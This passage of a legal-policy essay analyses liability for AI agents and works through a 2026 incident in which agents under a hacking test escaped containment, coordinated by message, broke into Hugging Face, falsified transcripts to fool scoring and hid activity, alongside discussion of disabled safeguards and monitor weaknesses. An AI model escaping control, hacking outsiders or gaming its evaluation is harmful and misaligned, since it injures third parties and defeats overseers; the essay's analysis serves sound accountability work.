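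The EU Court of Justice interpreted the old version in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Under the British statute, the test was whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect", and the European Commission objected that this turned strict liability back into negligence. The Court held that the test is objective and that the standard is the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of usual industry practice or what the particular producer knew. However, that knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro's example was that a European producer could hardly have been expected to find the work of a Manchurian researcher who published only in a local Chinese-language journal. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the statute more leniently than the directive allowed.

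An English case suggests how this might apply to AI. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period when these people were infected, it had no test to identify which bags. Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence, ruling that it covers unknown risks but not known risks that a producer cannot detect in a particular item.

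By that reasoning, an AI developer would struggle to use the defence for a kind of misbehaviour that researchers have already described, even if no test could have found it in that model. The developer would reply that its model's tendency was a new defect. The court would then have to decide how broadly to describe the defect, the same problem that arises in describing the harm. European courts have not settled this question for AI.

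Under the new wording, the relevant knowledge includes anything discoverable while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer may still control software that it updates. A company that learns of a dangerous tendency six months after release and keeps the model running unchanged cannot rely on what people knew on release day.

### Whether advanced AI is abnormally dangerous

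Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts or state legislatures should impose strict liability for advanced AI, as they do for blasting. Models are getting better at breaking into computer systems, and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect, so no precaution can eliminate the risk to digital infrastructure. Under this proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it would be jointly and severally liable for the harm. Courts would no longer have to study cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

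Porcaro admits that the claim would not be a "slam-dunk", because the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, while most AI break-ins so far have led to stolen data or financial loss. He suggests that the doctrine might extend to these attacks, especially where they cause physical harm.

The other parts of the *Restatement* test raise problems too. Porcaro calls the attack on Hugging Face a perfect example, but he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the attack, the case resembles the leaking rail car, and negligence law is enough. A better example would be an agent that broke out of a carefully isolated test.

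Common usage is also hard to judge. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the activity looks as unusual as blasting. But the *Restatement*'s commentary treats electricity distribution as common because the wires are everywhere, even though one company may run all the wires in a town. AI agents are becoming widespread too. A court could avoid this difficulty by classing a narrower activity as abnormally dangerous, such as testing a model's hacking skills on a system that can reach the internet.

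Lior reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to a tiger, whose owner is liable for a bite however strong the cage was. She concedes in an interview with Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that strict liability is not currently popular. She expects the law to move to negligence once developers find the "seat belts and the airbags" of AI. The history of cars offers little support for that sequence, because American courts mostly applied negligence to motorists from the start. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), for example, a Georgia court refused to class cars with ferocious animals.

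A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, goes furthest in holding makers liable for unforeseeable harm. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar the defence that an AI model "acted on its own" or unexpectedly. Smaller harms, such as an injury to one patient, would stay under existing law.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

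Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the fact that no liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, the victims bear 95 percent of the loss. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer too little reason to avoid the worst disasters, and the most extreme ones might leave no court to hear the case.

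In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and for requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's most original proposal is to award them also after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger, uninsurable one, even if nobody behaved recklessly.

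Suppose a way of deploying a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion and a 1 in 100 chance of a related accident that does $5 million of damage. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million, but the developer will never pay most of it. To make the developer bear that $10 million now, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million.

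This would reward developers for reducing the risk of disaster before one has happened, which ordinary damages cannot do. But a jury would have to estimate the 1 in 100,000 just after an accident, when hindsight is most likely to distort its judgment. If the right figure were 1 in a million, the award should have been $100 million.

The award in this example is also 200 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would be constitutional. Ten years earlier, in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources*, it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages against $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more. Weil's idea probably needs legislation specifying how to estimate the larger risk, and even then a court might strike down the result.

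### Innovation, insurance and incentives

Opponents of new liability usually argue first that it would hurt innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two of Senator Josh Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Several Republican senators make the related argument that the United States could fall behind China.

Strict liability is more likely to discourage useful work when much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. An agent might earn its developer 2 million a year and, after every reasonable precaution, do 3 million of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer keeps running it and the outsiders bear the loss, while under strict liability the developer shuts it down. Shutting it down is the right result if the 2 million is the agent's only benefit, but it makes society worse off if customers also gain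 5 million beyond what they pay. The developer could raise its price to cover the harm, but this may not work if much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, as can happen with medical research. The innovation objection is therefore stronger for some uses of AI than for others, and it is weak for a company's internal hacking tests.

Insurers object that they cannot price a risk that nobody can describe. Douglas cites a report that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is in "silent" cover, policies that neither include nor exclude it. A large claim could lead insurers to exclude AI, and a small developer might then be unable to operate. But when the developer escapes liability, the victim bears the risk, usually with less information and less money. American law dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires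 plant operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident but caps what they owe.

The best argument for strict liability is its effect on incentives. In the flood example, a company that has to pay for every flood has good reason to do the study, because doing nothing costs more than three times as much on average. Strict liability would largely resolve Rane's worry that developers benefit from not knowing. But victims would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which could be difficult if the developer kept no logs.

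A fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault would remove most of that burden. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) compares this "net" with ordinary tort claims, the "stick", and with a "carrot", under which developers get immunity in return for measures such as outside audits. Of the three, only the fund easily compensates the stranger in the opening example. But the fund gives developers little reason to be careful unless their contributions rise with the harm their products do.

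### Where American policy stands

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He accused AI companies of asking for an exemption (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The accusation has some basis, because OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. In the passage Bracken quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a much narrower request for a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

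Relying on lawsuits works only if existing law would make someone pay, which Weil doubts. He warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is accurate for the opening example but too broad for negligence, which covers an agent's harmful acts if someone was careless about a foreseeable risk.

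At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm praised the flexibility of the common law but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The next day Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) sets out its terms. A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes another idea under discussion, a "duty of care" that the commerce secretary would enforce.

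| Proposal | When a developer would be responsible | If nobody could have foreseen the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place | Probably not liable |
| Duty of care | It cannot show the commerce secretary that it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm | Probably in compliance |
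| CLAIM Act (draft) | Its agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Possibly liable, depending on the final wording |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its frontier model causes catastrophic harm | Liable |

The Hawley-Murphy bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability, since "should have known" is a constructive knowledge standard. It would mainly amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that a company could no longer escape a hacking charge by showing that no person intended the break-in. Criminal penalties for something a developer only should have known would be unusual, and courts would probably read that part narrowly. But the developer would need to have foreseen only that its agent could hack, not whom it would attack, and any company that tests models for hacking skills knows that hacking is possible.

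Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) explains that the Act would class AI systems as products. Claimants would no longer have to establish this case by case, but many claims under the Act would still depend on a failure to take reasonable care.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Trahan plans to pursue her liability legislation then, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Any bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump opposes mandatory rules, because overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support.

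State legislatures could act sooner, since tort law is mostly state law, but they would risk a fight with Washington. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan recalls that the White House told the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws. An administration that wants the courts to keep AI companies careful would undermine its own policy by stopping states from deciding when those companies have to pay.

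## A worked case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, so the company's responsibility depends mainly on what its staff had seen before July and what they did about it.

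### The timeline

Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The company was describing its own conduct, with lawyers and hired experts involved, so the report's dates are probably more reliable than its statements about who understood what.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An internal team | The report records no decision |
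| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders, who trace the activity to a hacking test and find the agents' messages | Advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store | Incident responders | Take the store offline, rebuild it and close the known route |
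| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | The report does not name whoever approved this | Restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Staff who deal with Hugging Face as a supplier | Ask whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert | Incident responders | Start stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
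| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds the connection | Senior management | Tell Hugging Face, then the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the models | Senior management | Stop the last known version on 29 July |

On 27 June the responders knew that agents were exchanging messages. More than a week later, according to OpenAI, this was still "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The report does not indicate that the team that had seen similar behaviour in May told either group. Knowledge was scattered, as it was with the overfilled tower at Texas City, but here the information was only weeks old and the people who had it could have messaged one another.

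The shutdown dates also need checking. OpenAI writes that all work with this family of models had reportedly stopped by 23 July, but it also writes that it stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. An investigator should ask what was still running on 24 July.

OpenAI later found that agents had also used other people's exposed login tokens to create material on Hugging Face on 26 May. It has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that researchers who reviewed the activity concluded that agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site itself for vulnerabilities. Both accounts rely on later reconstruction. OpenAI's internal team saw "disallowed internet access" at the time, but OpenAI does not say whether the team saw which sites the agents had visited.

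### The employees' warnings

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the opening of the story. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures afterwards.

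OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story. He also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its research. His response describes the company's general practice, so an investigator would still need the executives' account of this particular exchange.

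Employees also told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Investigators would want to interview Brockman and Stuckey, but their role in security decisions does not prove that either received the emails.

If the emails are genuine and complete, they prove that at least some executives had actual knowledge of a gap in monitoring, but not that anyone expected an attack on another company. Their exact dates matter because an email from February would give general notice of a weakness, while one from June, after a team had watched agents get onto the internet, would be much more damaging.

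Other reported warnings are harder to use. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Those concerns are evidence of a long-standing attitude, but the company had no agents like these then. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that someone warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to incidents of this kind. Such a warning would be more specific than the two emails about monitoring, but an investigator would have to find the original before relying on it.

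### How surprising the attack was

Ajeya Cotra provides some of the best evidence against reading every one of these entries, in hindsight, as a warning of the attack. She is a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous, and was one of three outsiders who examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI.

Cotra was unusually well placed to expect trouble. She and her colleague Hjalmar Wijk had led a METR report, published in May 2026, on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. OpenAI took part in the study. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the report concluded that agents at all four companies studied had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations. It also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face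 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents had escaped from test environments, and some had tried to hide what they had done.

Even so, Cotra has written that she began the investigation with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and that they were looking for the answers to their tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Platformer quotes her finding that most of the agents wanted information about how the test was scored, and reports that many other observers were shocked.

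Cotra says she did not see this coming. Her statement is better evidence of surprise than most witnesses can offer, because an expert who has been warning about AI has a strong incentive to claim she predicted it.

But she was surprised by the attack's scale, organisation and purpose, not by an agent escaping from a test. She also lacked information that OpenAI had. For example, she was astonished that agents were sending one another messages, which OpenAI's own staff had noticed in May and again on 27 June. Her account is therefore good evidence of what an informed outsider would have expected, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have expected.

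How much weight the alert of 27 June deserves depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's report doesn't give those figures, and an investigator should ask for them. But the responders had already confirmed that agents in a hacking test were using an internal system in a way nobody had approved. An investigator should therefore compare this case with other confirmed cases of that kind, rather than with all similar alerts, and there were probably not many.

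OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That phrase fairly describes the observation in May, but it fits 5 July poorly, when responders had found unauthorised accounts and programs on a system that agents had taken over. The responders could see from this that the agents had defeated the company's controls, even without knowing about Hugging Face.

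A good way to settle the matter would be to give security engineers at another company everything OpenAI had on file on the evening of 6 July, including the routine alerts, and ask whether they would restart the tests the next day. It may be hard to find engineers who do not follow AI news, but changing the names and a few technical details would help.

### What caused it

OpenAI blames the incident on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but none of the three events involved looks very unexpected. The test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents led them away from their goal.

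According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI examined this in its investigation. If the creators had already published the estimate, anyone at OpenAI could have read it before starting the test. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its staff had already seen the messages. The agents that took over the software store in late June were working on the same test, so the combination was not new either.

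Training had rewarded agents for finding ways around restrictions, which helps explain why the repairs of early July did not hold. The responders treated the takeover as a software fault. They closed the route, removed a shared password and reported the flaw to the software's developer. These steps were sensible but, somewhat like fitting a new padlock at Buncefield, they fixed the immediate fault without addressing its underlying cause. The agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, only about three hours after the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

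The tendency would also have been hard to measure by testing agents one at a time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent, and if it was higher, their share was smaller. But the failures were not independent. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the main message board joined in. A company that had measured how often a single agent attacks an outsider would have got a reassuringly low figure, but that figure was no longer useful once agents could recruit one another. The sightings of agents exchanging messages were therefore more important than they may have looked.

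OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards. It had a good reason to remove the filters that block hacking requests, because a model's hacking ability cannot be measured if it refuses to hack. That reason does not apply to a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts a person, because such monitoring need not change an agent's score. OpenAI already had such monitors but had mainly used them on agents that write code for its staff.

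OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved that system after learning what to look for, so the claim partly reflects hindsight. According to METR's summary of a test published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found several new weaknesses in the system in three weeks. But the agents in this incident wrote openly about cheating, so even a mediocre monitor would probably have caught some of them.

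Better monitoring alone would not have been enough. A tool raised an alert on 27 June and people investigated it, but the test continued because the on-call staff advised that it could. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a tool to halt all tests of a given type at once. Like Uber's changes after the crash in Tempe, these measures show only that such precautions were possible.

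The decision to resume on 7 July seems the most important of these causes for judging responsibility. The people who approved it could have learned about the messages, the missing monitors and the agents' earlier takeover by asking their colleagues. Waiting until the tests had no path to the internet would probably have prevented the attack, whatever the models' tendencies. The models' training matters more for preventing the next incident, because a company cannot keep every capable model in isolation forever.

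### Applying the legal tests

The parties could describe the harm in at least two ways.

- An AI agent under test gets onto the internet without permission and interferes with another company's computers.
- About 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another organise themselves and spend more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems, looking for clues about how their test is scored.

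Nobody could have predicted the second description, as Cotra's surprise confirms. But a claimant generally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Hugging Face would say that OpenAI lacked a proper barrier between a hacking test and other people's computers, and a developer needs to foresee only the first description to see why that barrier matters. OpenAI evidently did foresee it, because its report lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the risks it designed its controls to address.

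Foreseeability at this level was therefore never seriously in doubt, but the extent of OpenAI's duty to address the risk changed between May and July.

Before 26 May, OpenAI had to build a reasonable barrier and check that it worked. It built one, and it can argue that agents got through by using unknown flaws in another company's software. This is a respectable defence, though a company testing whether its agents can find unknown flaws should expect them to find some. If the employees had sent their emails by that date, executives also had a reason to review the monitoring.

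By 26 May, a team had seen agents go where they were not allowed. That was enough to require an inquiry, though probably not enough to require OpenAI to stop training its models. The inquiry would have meant reading logs for a few days, and telling the security team would have taken almost no effort.

OpenAI later identified the May activity on Hugging Face from records of that period, which suggests that the information was available. But the company used newer methods and knew exactly which name to search for, so a claimant would need an expert to show that an ordinary review in early June would also have found the activity.

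On **27 June**, the warning now concerned a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. Pausing that one test until somebody understood what the agents were doing would have been a modest precaution. OpenAI's best reply is that the responders had apparently seen agents moving only through the company's own network and had no evidence of harm to anyone else.

**5 to 7 July.** OpenAI was in a much weaker position by this point. Agents had just taken control of an internal system during the same test, and engineers had spent about two days on repairs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-week pause would have cost $10 million and a break-in would have cost outsiders $100 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, the pause was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a break-in by more than 10 percentage points. To justify restarting, a manager would therefore have needed good evidence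 that the repairs had made another escape unlikely. Finishing the test on time also had value, but that value would have to be very large to outweigh the risk, since OpenAI could have run the same test in August.

OpenAI would argue that it had fixed the problem it knew about, and that the agents then used a different flaw. It might compare this to *Doughty*, in which the eruption of the vat was a separate danger from the splash. Hugging Face would cite *Hughes* and argue that the second flaw was another way for the same danger to cause harm. Hugging Face seems to have the better argument, because the danger was that the agents were searching for a way out, and closing one route gave OpenAI little reason to think they would stop.

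OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's own security weaknesses contributed to its loss, which might reduce the damages. Hugging Face would also have to prove that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss, although OpenAI's statement about its new monitoring system would help it do so.

The critic Gary Marcus predicts that, if anybody sues OpenAI over the attack, the report about the ignored employees will be "Exhibit One" and punitive damages will be high (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The emails would be much better evidence than a headline about them, and would probably matter most to punitive damages, because an executive who knowingly chose speed over monitoring looks more reckless than a responder who misjudged an alert. But a court would need to read the whole exchange, and should also ask how many other employees had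 sent similar warnings about tests that ended safely.

### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and the third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement contained seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report.

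The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder describes the access METR called for, which can be compared with the access the investigators got.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
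| Read complete transcripts | They had about 1,300, which covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board |
| Interview staff | They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | They spent six days at OpenAI's offices |

The chosen period matters most for foreseeability. It begins a month after the internal team saw agents reach the internet and ends six days before the alert of 19 July, which led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the break-in. It includes the alert of 27 June and the restart, but almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators' report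 covers the agents in detail but contains very little about the people in charge of them, which limits its use in judging whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests.

The investigators disclosed that they took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services to analyse the data, and that OpenAI had removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI invited them back twice when two days proved too short, and gave them transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Without their work, the public would have only OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do.

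At least 7 percent of the transcripts used as evidence contained entries that agents had falsified while trying out ways to fool the scoring program. The investigators found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Future investigators should at least use a model from a different company and check a random sample by hand.

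METR's proposal goes well beyond what happened at OpenAI. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents and open the worst ones to a deeper inquiry. Independent researchers would lead or review that inquiry, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would answer questions about causes that no outsider can answer today.

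However, the proposal concentrates on the models, and the Princeton researchers who object to the word "rogue" think an investigation should begin elsewhere. Investigators need emails, meeting notes and interviews with managers as well as researchers to find out who approved the restart on 7 July, because rerunning a model will not show that. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and its August report does not identify who made the decisions. The company's outside lawyers hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help them, so OpenAI may claim that some of that work is legally privileged.

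The investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that no US government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. It would resemble the NTSB, and Congress would have to decide whether to keep its reports out of court, as it has with the NTSB's.

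### Official investigations and the November lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission has the most direct way of getting OpenAI's records. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that its investigation covers all three organizations. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

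The FTC's investigation is about consumer protection, which fits this case awkwardly. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face was not harmed as a consumer of OpenAI's products, so the FTC may concentrate on whether the companies misled customers about safety. Documents from the investigation could still show who knew what on 7 July. The agency should be careful in judging the cause, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said publicly that agents in many such incidents were only following instructions.

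Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation through a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. He gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the incident and OpenAI's response (midian182, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). Senator Richard Blumenthal had sent a separate letter on 9 September with a deadline of 24 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. A Senate inquiry can put useful facts on the public record, but it cannot award Hugging Face damages.

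State action is at an earlier stage. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and according to Common Dreams, several attorneys general have "expressed interest" in it, which could mean anything from an informal inquiry to a lawsuit.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI may dispute whether those powers apply to a break-in that took place in July. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).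 If they are right, the exemption would protect a company at a stage when its models may have the fewest safeguards.

The consumer group Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation in July, after reports that the agents had also got into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 12 November it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They are using California's laws against unfair business practices to try to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

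Those warnings make it hard for the leaders to claim that they thought the technology was harmless. They are much less useful for deciding whether OpenAI was careless in July, because a warning that AI might destroy humanity does not help anyone decide whether to restart a particular test on Tuesday or wait until August. The alert of 27 June does help with that decision. If courts use public warnings as evidence against the executives who give them, executives also have a reason to stop giving them.
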